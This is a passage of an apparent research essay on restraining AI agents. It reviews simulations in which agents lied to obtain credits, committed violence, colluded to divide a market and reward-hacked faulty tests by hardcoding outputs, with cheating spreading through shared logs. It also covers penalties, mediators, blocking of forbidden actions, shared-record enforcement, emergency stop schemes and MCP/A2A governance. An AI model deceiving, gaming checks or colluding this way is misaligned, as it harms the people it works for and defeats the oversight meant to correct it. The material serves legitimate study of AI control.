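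Whether the replacement is good enough depends on the job. Someone who used Fable 5 to summarise contracts could switch to Opus 4.8 or an open model the same evening and lose little. But organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks had no open equivalent in June, when GLM-5.3 was still two months away. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing Mythos set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The more users depend on the newest models, the less credibly they can threaten to leave.

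A customer whom Anthropic has banned for attempted hacking can also switch to an open model. A lag of several months is a tolerable compromise between these concerns. Most customers can leave a provider that treats them badly without giving up much, while the newest and most dangerous abilities stay for a time on servers that someone can switch off. If the lag grew to several years, leaving would put customers far behind their competitors, so they would have to rely on appeals like the one to Kessler.

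## Do rules, penalties and mediators restrain AI agents?

Being able to leave or appeal protects people from whoever makes the rules, but it doesn't help if agents ignore those rules. Researchers have tested whether agents follow rules mostly in simulations, where they can change one rule and hold everything else constant. In these experiments, telling agents what was forbidden often had little effect. Blocking the forbidden action worked best, if software could recognise it. Penalties worked mainly on agents that were pursuing what the penalty took away, such as profit.

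### Five towns with the same laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns differed only in the model that ran the agents. Agents could work, talk, vote and propose laws, but they could also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. They died if they ran out of energy. Each town's constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions all prohibited violence, theft, arson and deception. Nothing enforced these prohibitions, and reporting a crime at the police station had no effect on the offender.

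| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Violence | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | None | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | Extreme | 5 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 (all died within four days) | Extreme | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | Low | 0 |
| **All four models mixed** | 3 | Medium | 12 |

The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents lied. In a typical lie, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, although the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. Grok agents lied about as often per day, but they were active for only four days.

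An operator can use these results to choose a well-behaved model for its own agents, but it can't choose the models of the agents they meet. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes. Grok agents broke the law in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues think the calmer majority restrained them. They may be right, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents.

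The study used small, cheap models because running dozens of agents for two weeks is expensive. Akkil and colleagues publish one run per town and report that repeated runs ended much the same way.

### How cheating spreads

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it sees other agents get away with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, a test might expect an addition program to return 5 for 2 + 2, so a correct program would fail. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task as specified, and forbade them from cheating by adding a line that returns 5 for exactly that input. Vaid preregistered the methods and predictions for all 17 experiments before collecting the data.

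Most of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% of them cheated. When they worked in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 without it. Agents seem to have inferred from this accurate description of the check that they could pass it without following the rule.

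Cheating then spread through the team's shared log. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the log still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent who cheated.

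Other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, so a shared record that all parties can check also exposes the method to every reader. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the log would stop the cheating from spreading. If it did, the parties would have to give up some of the evidence they need to check on one another, or at least hide it from their agents.

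Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only if they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the log had not labelled the cheat, and 82% if the log had labelled it as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. When the honest agents were silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the final share was 12%.

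The habit faded without the earlier conversation. When the same conversation moved on to another problem with an empty log, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% broke it. Restarting agents between jobs may therefore be an easy partial remedy.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about the same company's other models. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used Luna alone. Honest agents in these experiments could also never pass all the tests, which made cheating more tempting than it is in most real work.

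### Fines for dividing a market

The agents in both studies knew the rules and faced no penalty for breaking them. *Institutional AI* adds penalties through what it calls a governance graph, which has three parts:

1. **The manifest** is a public file, fixed before the first round. It lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moves a firm from one state to another, including back to good standing.
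2. **The Oracle** is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It reads the public record of each round and opens a case when the figures cross a set threshold.
3. **The Controller** checks that the manifest allows the next step, applies the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite.

The experiment tested this in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms, each run by an AI agent, sold the same two goods. The agents could not message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

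This example uses demand and costs from an earlier experiment that the study set out to replicate. If the two firms together make Q units of a good, its price is 100 − Q/2 dollars. One firm makes the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If each firm chooses its best output given the other's, it makes about 47 units of the good that costs it $40 and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round.

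If each firm instead makes only the good that costs it less to produce, it can sell 60 units at $70 and make a profit of $1,800. Dividing the market this way earns each firm an extra $356 per round, while buyers get fewer goods at higher prices. The theoretical half of *Institutional AI* points out that each agent is doing what its owner asked.

Let p be the chance that dividing the market leads to a penalty, and S the size of the penalty. A firm that cares only about profit will stop if:

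p × S ≥ extra profit from dividing the market

The lowest fine is 35% of a round's profit, or $630 in this example. With that fine, dividing the market for one round no longer pays if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. With the highest fine, which is the whole $1,800, a 20% chance is enough.

The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. It scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good.

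| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| **A written constitution that forbids collusion** | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| **The governance graph, with enforced penalties** | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written constitution made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The threat alone was usually not enough, since the Controller took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run.

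These results are good evidence that fines can change what profit-seeking agents do, but weaker evidence that buyers were better off. The Oracle monitored specialisation and market dominance, which also determined the score, and the firms saw a notice in every round listing what it monitored. The firms may have learned to keep those figures low while still holding back output. The paper accepts that agents could game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall came from the fines themselves. The prices buyers paid would be a better measure of the harm.

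### Contracts, mediators and courts

A platform can change the terms of an interaction so that agents don't benefit from cheating, instead of punishing them afterwards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this, using six models and four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off.

One of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an extra point whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. The four mechanisms work as follows:

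- **Contract:** Each player agrees to pay the other 2 points for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2.
- **Mediator:** Players can let a mediator choose for them. If both do, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf, so the player who stayed out gets at most 1.
- **Repetition:** After each round, there is an 80% chance that the same two players meet again. Against a partner who never forgives, a player who always cooperates expects 10 points in total. One who defects from the start expects 3, then 1 in each of about four more rounds, for a total of 7.
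- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and can see how each new partner behaved before.

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, although reputation gives a weaker guarantee when it includes too little history. In practice, the models did much better with some mechanisms than others. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

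Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tried a wider range of mechanisms in a barter market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. After round 50, the researchers added 4 attackers that always did this, then raised their number to 8 after round 100 and 16 after round 150.

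The table shows the results from the games and the market. In the games, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The market figures are the average points an honest agent earned over 200 rounds.

| Mechanism | Games, before selection | Games, after selection | Barter market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1,209 |
| **Reputation** | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured | 1,105 |
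| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 | Part of every market |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1,556 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1,130 |
| **Freedom to drop trading partners** | – | – | 1,352 |
| **Escalating official penalties** | – | – | 1,288 |
| **Court** | – | – | 852 |
| **Punishment by other agents** | – | – | 685 |

The mediator did well in both settings. In the market, it carried out a trade on the agreed terms if both sides used it, so neither could cheat. It charged no fee, and agents used it for 58% of trades.

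An agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from a cheat, but it got nothing back, so each agent had a reason to leave punishment to others. In the court market, a victim paid 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it succeeded, but was fined another 2 if it failed. Filing was therefore worthwhile only if the victim had at least a 60% chance of winning. Agents could check a public ledger of trades before they filed, but few cheats faced a complaint. Honest agents in the punishment and court markets earned much less than in the market with no mechanism, even in the first 50 rounds, before any attackers arrived.

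Contracts ranked first among the mechanisms in the games but did worse than no mechanism in the market. In the games, players voted once on a contract and the software collected the payments. In the market, agents had to negotiate a new contract for each deal, and many refused to sign or let the offer expire. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market without contracts. A standard contract that agents can accept in one step might prevent many of these failures, but Ng and Shen did not test one.

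The escalating penalties were adapted from the governance graph in the Cournot experiment. They raised earnings by only about 7% here, which could easily be chance, because Ng and Shen ran each version of the market once. Ng and Shen also tried six increasingly refined attacks on the mediator's market. The first raised honest agents' earnings by 14% and the last lowered them by 13%, so differences of that size are weak evidence. The mediator's 29% lead over no mechanism is more convincing, partly because Tewolde and colleagues found something similar in a different setting.

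Agents could also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents sharing a fishery proposed laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were scarcer, the figure was 5% in both cases. The wording of the ballot mattered a lot. A law that expelled a member passed 8% of the time if the ballot's preview named the victim, and 55% if the expulsion would only happen in a later crisis. A platform that asks agents to approve its rules could therefore get very different answers depending on who writes the summary.

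### Making the crime impossible

Refusing a forbidden action goes further than any of these mechanisms. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested it in CoordX World, a smaller version of Emergence World that they rebuilt from the published prompts and logs. It ran for two or three simulated days with ten agents. All ten used a Grok model, which the researchers chose because the original Grok town was so violent. The agents had 39 tools, including four for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson.

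Study 1 compared several ways of handling these actions, with three runs of each. Runs with no enforcement averaged 12.3 crimes. Runs in which every action went into a signed record that nobody used averaged 8.7, but the difference means little because runs without enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. When the software checked each action against a rule and refused all four types of crime, there were none.

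The zero crime count was almost inevitable, since the software blocked the crimes and the agents had no way to attack it. The agents still kept trying, and the software blocked 87 attempts over three runs. In another version, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one run agents used up their allowance of intimidation and then moved on to punching. A list of forbidden actions therefore has to cover the substitutes too. Preventing crime also didn't make a town prosper, and one of the three crime-free towns collapsed because most of its agents ran out of energy.

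Study 2 compared refusal with punishment. Over five runs of each condition, there were no crimes with refusal, 191 with no enforcement, 267 when punishment relied on witnesses and 260 when it relied on the signed record. This was a poor test of punishment, because victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. Chance also played a large part, with the number of crimes per run ranging from 2 to 123 when punishment relied on the signed record.

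In Study 3, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. The witness figure is largely an assumption, because the researchers based a witness report's chance of success on crime statistics for New South Wales, Australia. With the signed record, every report that matched a real crime succeeded, and the other 8% of reports didn't match any crime.

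Agents committed 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witnesses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cannot tell whether the record itself caused the drop, because the prompt in the signed-record condition also told agents that a reported crime is always proven. Telling them this might have had the same effect without the record.

An agent called Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in Study 3 and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, the offender typically committed another crime on its next turn, one simulated hour later. Offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them. The researchers had kept Anchor's original character description, which included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict.

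Study 3 therefore mostly tests one character, Anchor. In Emergence World's mixed town, a Gemini model played Anchor, so Grok agents may have behaved better there partly because none of them had Anchor's instructions.

### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues made a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common crime. It gained the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that raised an agent's pay. A proven report cost the offender 210. The expected penalty is the share of crimes reported, times the chance of proof, times 210:

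- **With the signed record:** 0.33 × 1 × 210 = 69, so a crime gained 11 points on average.
- **With witnesses:** 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34, so a crime gained 46 points on average.

With a record that gave certain proof, intimidation would have become unprofitable if victims and witnesses had reported 38% of cases instead of 33%. With witnesses alone, they would have had to report 78%. In theory, raising the penalty to about 240 points with the record, or 500 with witnesses alone, would also have made intimidation unprofitable. As in the Cournot market, the outcome depends on how the expected penalty compares with the gain, and the expected penalty depends heavily on whether people or agents report.

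The size of a penalty matters only to an agent that is trying to collect points. The Cournot firms had instructions to maximise profit, which a fine reduced, but Anchor had instructions to create conflict. In Study 2, removing the effects of Influence didn't clearly reduce crime. A penalty of 500 points therefore probably wouldn't have stopped Anchor, although it might have deterred the other agents.

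Suspending such an agent would work whatever its goals are, and penalising its owner might too, because the owner can rewrite its instructions. The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would penalise owners automatically. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also expect courts, contracts and liability to continue to apply to owners, with the signed record as evidence. In practice, penalties may work mostly by leading owners who lose money to change their agents' instructions, but none of the experiments included such an owner.

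### Harm that breaks no rule

Software can block an action only if it can detect that action. CoordX World's rules could detect a call to the punching tool, but not a misleading message or an agreement between two agents to act against a third. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure such harms, which they leave to model training and monitoring.

In the most effective attack on the mediator's market, an attacker would mention a real trade that anyone could look up, then add that the partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Honest agents could confirm the trade but couldn't check the accusation. During the first 50 rounds of the attack, they made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than under the simple attackers. The mediator still protected the trades that took place, but it couldn't make agents trade with partners they had come to distrust.

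Lies about facts that the platform records are easier to deal with. When an agent in the Claude town falsely claimed to have no credits left, the platform could have shown its balance from the ledger next to its request. This method doesn't work for claims about intentions or about anything that happens outside the platform.

Collusion is difficult to block for a different reason. In the Cournot market, each firm's output was legal in any single round, and the harm came from a pattern over many rounds. Refusing individual actions would not have caught it, so penalties after the fact are still useful. Even a rule that software enforces perfectly can reward the wrong behaviour. Vaid's agents passed the automatic check because one of its tests was wrong.

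Stricter rules can also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test of CaMeL, the system that controls where an agent's information may flow, in which agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence. The researchers did not measure this loss in their own experiments, where the four forbidden tools had no legitimate use. It would be harder to avoid blocking useful work in a real marketplace, because the same payment or file transfer can be legitimate in one deal and fraudulent in another.

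The Cournot, barter and CoopEval experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable agents could be easier or harder to restrain. They may be better at working out that an enforced fine outweighs the profit, which would make penalties more effective, but they may also be better at finding harmful actions that the rules allow. In CoopEval's simulated selection, the models that earned the most also cooperated more once a mediator or contract was in place, which is some reason for optimism.

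In all of these experiments, agents could rely on the software that applied the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the shared record they tested, acknowledge that an ordinary central log would have provided the same proof in Studies 1 to 3, where one honest program checked every action. They let the platform's operator cheat only in Study 4.

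## Must one party enforce the rules between agents of different owners?

An honest central host can enforce rules between agents as well as a shared record can, and usually costs less to run. The case for a shared record therefore rests on the risk that the host will cheat. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it has a motive to cheat, and the other sellers can't inspect its log. If every organisation checks every action for itself, no host can quietly favour its own agents. But any one organisation may then be able to delay the others, and nobody has the authority to undo a mistake.

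### How organisations check an action together

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the two arrangements in Study 4, the last of their experiments in CoordX World. Their shared record is a tree of signed entries, and each organisation checks it with its own software, called a node. A short document called a type contains the agreed rules. Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026), in *CoordX Types*, describe how nodes apply it. When an agent acts, the process is as follows:

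1. The agent's software writes the action as an entry, attaches it to an earlier entry and signs it. Only the holder of the right key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
2. The other organisations receive copies through relays, which pass on encrypted data that they can't read.
3. Each node checks the signature and whether the agent had permission to write the entry.
4. Each node then applies the type, looking only at the entry and the earlier ones it depends on. It admits the entry if every rule holds and refuses it if one fails. If the node lacks an earlier entry that it needs, the verdict is "waiting".
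5. In Study 4, the town's software carried out the action only if the nodes of every organisation except the agent's own had admitted it.

The same rules and entries always give the same verdict, so anyone who doubts a verdict can repeat the check.

A complaint works in a similar way. When a victim or witness reports a crime, the nodes of every organisation except the accused agent's check their own copies for the signed entry. If they all find it and had admitted it, the complaint succeeds and the software penalises the offender. The offender's organisation can't destroy the evidence because the others hold copies.

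Signatures can't prove everything a complaint may need. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, can prove that something happened, but not that something didn't happen or that a fact is still current. So a client could more easily prove that a supplier took a job than that the supplier never delivered. *From Conversations to Commitments* adds that a signature identifies the account that accepted an offer, but not whether the account holder had authority to bind the company.

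Nodes also can't stop two valid actions from conflicting. A buyer with $500 could promise all of it to two sellers at the same moment. Each promise is valid given what came before it, so the nodes admit both. The type can label the money as spent twice, but by then both sellers may have shipped their goods. A host that handles requests one at a time would refuse the second promise.

Deadlines are difficult for a similar reason: a CoordX type has no access to a clock. In a call for bids, a named timekeeper has to sign an entry that closes the bidding and lists the offers received. A dishonest timekeeper could leave out the lowest offer. That bidder could show its signed offer but would struggle to prove that the offer arrived in time.

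### When the host cheats

Study 4 had ten agents, split at random among three organisations. Organisations A and B had three each, and C had four, including Anchor, which was instructed to create conflict. In the central design, C ran the platform, blocked forbidden actions, kept the only log and judged complaints. In the shared design, each organisation ran its own node. The researchers tested each design with C honest and with C cheating, and ran each combination five times for two simulated days.

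An ordinary program did the cheating, so no AI agent decided to cheat. It let C's agents skip the check and deleted their crimes from C's log. Every four simulated hours, it also made one of C's agents falsely accuse one of A's or B's agents of intimidation.

| Condition | Crimes | Forbidden actions blocked | False complaints upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central host, honest** | 0 | 69 | None filed |
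| **Central host, cheating** | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| **Shared record, all honest** | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| **Shared record, C cheating** | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed against its side, including 15 from C's own agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. With the shared record, C's node approved 79 forbidden actions by its agents, but A and B refused every one.

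These results followed from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge by treating them as checks that the experiment worked. If only the host approves actions and judges complaints, it can lie about both. Under the shared rules, C's approval of its own agents' actions had no effect. The figures also depend on the script, which filed 11 false complaints per run. They show that the software applied its rules correctly, but they don't measure how often a real host would cheat.

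The researchers expected the agents of A and B to respond to a cheating host by reporting fewer crimes once their complaints kept failing, and by retaliating, but the agents did neither. They filed 3 complaints on the first day, when they suffered 11 crimes, and 24 on the second, when they suffered 21. They attempted 5 crimes against C's agents under the cheating host and 6 under the honest one, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents.

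Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that current agents can't be relied on to notice a dishonest host. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because every agent's prompt, even under the cheating host, included the claim that "a reported crime is proven from the record". An agent that believed this had good reason to keep complaining. The agents also had only two days to organise against the host.

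Both designs still relied on one program to carry out the approved actions correctly. No single program does this in a real network, where a bank moves the money and a cloud company runs the code. If either ignores the nodes' verdicts, the shared record can't stop it.

The study also left out a central host with a few safeguards. All 55 false complaints would have failed if a complaint had required the accused agent's signature on the action, and someone other than the host had checked that signature. An outside auditor with a live copy of the log could have detected the deletions. The host could still have let Anchor's crimes happen, but it would have left evidence. For many businesses, this arrangement would be cheaper than checking everything themselves.

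### Two conspirators, or one obstructive member

Only one organisation cheated in Study 4, but under the stated rules two could work together to frame a third's agent. A complaint against one of A's agents needs confirmation from B and C, so it succeeds if both falsely claim to have found the entry. They couldn't forge the agent's signature, but in the study C's node claimed to have found entries that didn't exist. To prevent this, the software that applies penalties would have to check the signature itself.

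B and C couldn't get a forbidden action of their own past A, because A's node would refuse it. But they could exploit a badly behaved agent belonging to A. If that agent attempted a crime, B and C could admit the entry, let the crime happen and then use genuine evidence to convict the agent.

A single organisation can block an honest action. Agents in the town had to work to earn credits, which they spent on the energy they needed to live. Work could be refused like any other action, so C's node could have blocked every shift by the agents of A and B. This would have killed those agents once their credits ran out, without C committing a crime.

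| Aim | Dishonest organisations needed with a central host | Dishonest organisations needed with Study 4's shared record |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry out one's own forbidden action** | 1 (the host) | 3 |
| **Convict an innocent agent** | 1 (the host) | 2 |
| **Block an honest action** | 1 (the host) | 1 (any except the agent's own) |

An openly false refusal is easy to expose because anyone can repeat the check. But a node can also claim to be waiting for an earlier entry, or not answer at all, and the other nodes can't tell either from a bad connection.

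A lower threshold would make blocking harder. Suppose there are n organisations, and both actions and complaints need approval from k of the n − 1 organisations other than the one whose agent acted or stands accused. Then:

- k dishonest organisations can convict an innocent agent
- n − k can block an honest action

The number of organisations needed to force a false conviction and the number needed to block a decision always add up to n, the total number of organisations, so a rule that protects better against one abuse protects less well against the other. With ten organisations and a unanimous rule (k = 9), a false conviction takes nine conspirators, but one organisation can block any decision. With k = 6, a false conviction takes six conspirators and blocking a decision takes four.

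Unanimity is fragile even when everyone is honest. If each node works 99% of the time and fails independently, the other nine are all available only about 91% of the time. With 30 organisations, this falls to about 75%.

In *Cambium*, Ahmed, Toliver and Pavlova (2026) propose a system for larger groups that randomly assigns members to small committees and changes the committees after every cycle. Each committee certifies its members' entries, and the network combines the results into one short fingerprint of the whole set. Anyone can later prove that an entry was in the set, and no single party chooses what goes in.

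A committee of 16 needs 11 signatures to certify a result. If it certifies two conflicting results, at least 11 + 11 − 16 = 6 members must have signed both, and their signatures identify them. Six members can also block any result by not signing, but there is no proof that they did so on purpose. In a large network, conflicting final results are extremely unlikely as long as fewer than a third of members are dishonest. But with committees of this size, about 22% of members could probably stall the network by withholding signatures, which would leave the record correct but prevent anyone from adding to it.

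### Finding and trusting strangers

These systems assume that the organisations already know one another. To work with strangers, an agent also has to find them, establish who they are and decide whether to trust them. A central host could do this for it, but *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents could do it among themselves.

An agent that needs help sends a short summary of the task to its neighbours in a network for that topic, and they pass it on. Agents that find the summary relevant ask for the full description and connect to the sender directly. The two sides then check each other's identity and reputation and negotiate terms.

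In simulations with up to 200 agents, this method always found a partner, even when many agents kept going offline. A central directory was faster and used fewer resources under stable conditions, but its success rate fell to 87.5% in the largest network with the most disruption, because some of its listings were out of date. This figure somewhat understates the directory's reliability, since a single failed contact counted as a failure. If failures were independent, trying a second listing would raise the success rate to about 98%.

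A network can also split the directory itself among many computers, each storing part of the index. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes such a system, with signed records so that users can check where a listing came from. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a split directory was also fast when conditions were stable and hampered by outdated listings when they weren't.

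Zhang and colleagues propose identifying each agent by linking it to a responsible user, its exact program and settings, and a public record used in disputes. An agent could prove that it was running the registered program without revealing the program. In tests, each proof took about 39 to 190 seconds to produce but only about 70 milliseconds to check. Producing a proof for every message would take too long, so agents would produce most proofs in batches or when a dispute arose.

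Somebody still has to verify the user behind the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that websites have Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically, but agents have no equivalent issuer that everyone trusts. Since decentralised networks can't reliably cancel a credential, they make credentials expire quickly. If one lasts 24 hours and someone steals it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 12 hours on average. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but are inconvenient for agents that run for weeks.

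Reputation is the weakest part of the design. In one simulated attack, malicious agents earned good reputations for writing code, then moved to security reviews and did bad work. When agents had a single reputation score for all fields, the attack succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when clients chose at random. Zhang and colleagues' method limits how much reputation carries over between fields and destroys an agent's deposit after verified fraud. It reduced the success rate to 2.9%, mostly because of the lost deposits. But its false-positive rate was 55%, so in a network with 990 honest agents and 10 attackers, it would catch nine or ten attackers and wrongly flag about 540 honest agents.

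Zhang and colleagues accept that the method needs better calibration, appeals and human oversight before anyone uses it for serious penalties. An appeal needs a judge whom both sides accept, which brings back part of the central host's role.

Other designs rely on institutions from the start. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), trust comes from organisations that formally vouch for agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a credential from a recognised financial authority to appear in searches as a financial adviser. Such credentials are probably more reliable than reputation scores, and a network can accept them from several issuers. But a new agent without a credential would be missing from searches, just as if a central directory had left it out.

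### Speed, privacy and repair

Distributed checking can be fast. A Cambium cycle took 12 milliseconds with 8 computers and 148 milliseconds with 256, which is fast enough for most business. Those tests used committees of four and only simulated slow members. In a separate simulation of 4,096 members in committees of 16, 37 of 40 cycles succeeded with 5% of members offline, but none succeeded with 10% offline. Larger committees handled absences better but must exchange more messages.

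Privacy is a more serious problem. In CoordX World, every organisation held a copy of every entry, so a supplier could have read its competitors' deals. An organisation can encrypt an entry so that only some of the others can read it, but then the rest can't fully check it. Relays can also see who exchanges entries with whom, and when. A central host sees everything too, but it can keep competitors from seeing one another's business.

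Mistakes on a shared record are hard to repair because nobody can remove an entry from the copies that others hold. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A marketplace could cancel the sale through its disputes process. On a shared record, the buyer would need the seller to agree to a new entry that reverses the old one.

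A cooling-off period would help, and the parties could write one into their rules. But a CoordX type has no clock, so they would again need a timekeeper to confirm when the period had ended. Actions that consist of several entries are also risky, because some entries may never arrive. For example, a payment could be on the record while the matching delivery order is missing.

### Who writes the rules

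Anyone can publish a CoordX type, and there is no official list. Each record refers to its type by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the exact text, so changing one word produces a different type. This protects members from a host that suddenly changes its terms, but it also means nobody can fix a bad rule for everyone. If a type did not forbid punching, each organisation would have to adopt a new type, and the one whose agents punched would have little reason to agree.

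A small supplier can't easily threaten to leave a record on which its largest customer trades. The other participants could move to a new record without that customer, but they would lose its business. The customer may therefore effectively write the rules, much as a few large investors could control Goertzel's network.

Whoever writes the software also has influence. CoordX publishes ready-made types for tasks such as voting and approving documents, and most companies would probably use them unchanged. A company can protect itself by writing its own checking software from the published definition, but few will have the time or skill.

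In Cambium, existing members approve membership changes. If approval required two-thirds of nine members, four could keep out a competitor. Ahmed and colleagues recommend published rules for admission and removal, a record of who authorised each restart, and a way for members to contest their exclusion. Cambium counts entries that are missing from a cycle, so a member with a slow connection could at least show that the network kept leaving it out.

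### Stopping everything in an emergency

A central host can pause its whole platform with one decision. Under Study 4's rules, one organisation could stop all the other organisations' agents by refusing every entry, and two could stop everyone. The veto that allows obstruction can therefore also be used to stop agents in an emergency. A lower threshold such as k = 6 makes obstruction harder, but five of the ten organisations would then have to act together to stop everyone.

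This stops only actions that need approval on the record. The agents could still send emails or trade elsewhere.

An order for many agents to stop would be fairly easy to spread. In Zhang and colleagues' design, agents pass messages from neighbour to neighbour, and messages that revoke earlier ones have priority. If the number of agents that have received an order doubles each round, it reaches a million in 20 rounds. But for the order to work, owners must have set up their agents to obey it, and the agents must be able to check who sent it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that a system which obeys any plausible order can be "commandeered as easily as halted".

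*The Law of Stop* also discusses processors that stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. If they needed renewal every 24 hours, withholding it would stop them all within a day, including those that run downloaded models. But whoever issued the renewals would have more power than any marketplace host, and a fault in their office could shut down a hospital.

Members of a network could instead agree in advance to share the power to stop agents. For example, seven independent bodies could each hold a key, with any three able to order a 24-hour pause and five needed to extend it. Two corrupt bodies could not cause or prevent a pause on their own. The pause would bind only agents whose owners had joined the agreement. To stop other agents, someone would have to act against their owners, model hosts or data centres.

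## Who has authority over agent networks today

As of December 2026, nobody can order every agent on a network to stop, or even list them all. Standards groups write the protocols, site owners decide which agents to let in, operators are responsible for their own agents, and governments regulate the companies involved. Some of these powers are binding (a court or regulator can enforce them), others are voluntary (people can ignore them or leave), and several much-discussed measures are still only proposals.

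### Who controls MCP and A2A

Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, but both companies have handed their protocols to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a part of the Linux Foundation that started in December 2025. A2A moved there on 17 August 2026, according to AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). By then AAIF had more than 250 members, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers.

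The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. Each project keeps full control of its technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), so the board doesn't decide what goes into MCP.

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by posting it publicly, under a process introduced in Model Context Protocol's *Governance for MCP* (2025). According to Model Context Protocol's governance page, six core maintainers and two lead maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and the leads can veto any decision. They hold their positions as individuals, with no term limit and no seats reserved for companies. Even so, the four who spoke at the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) worked for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI.

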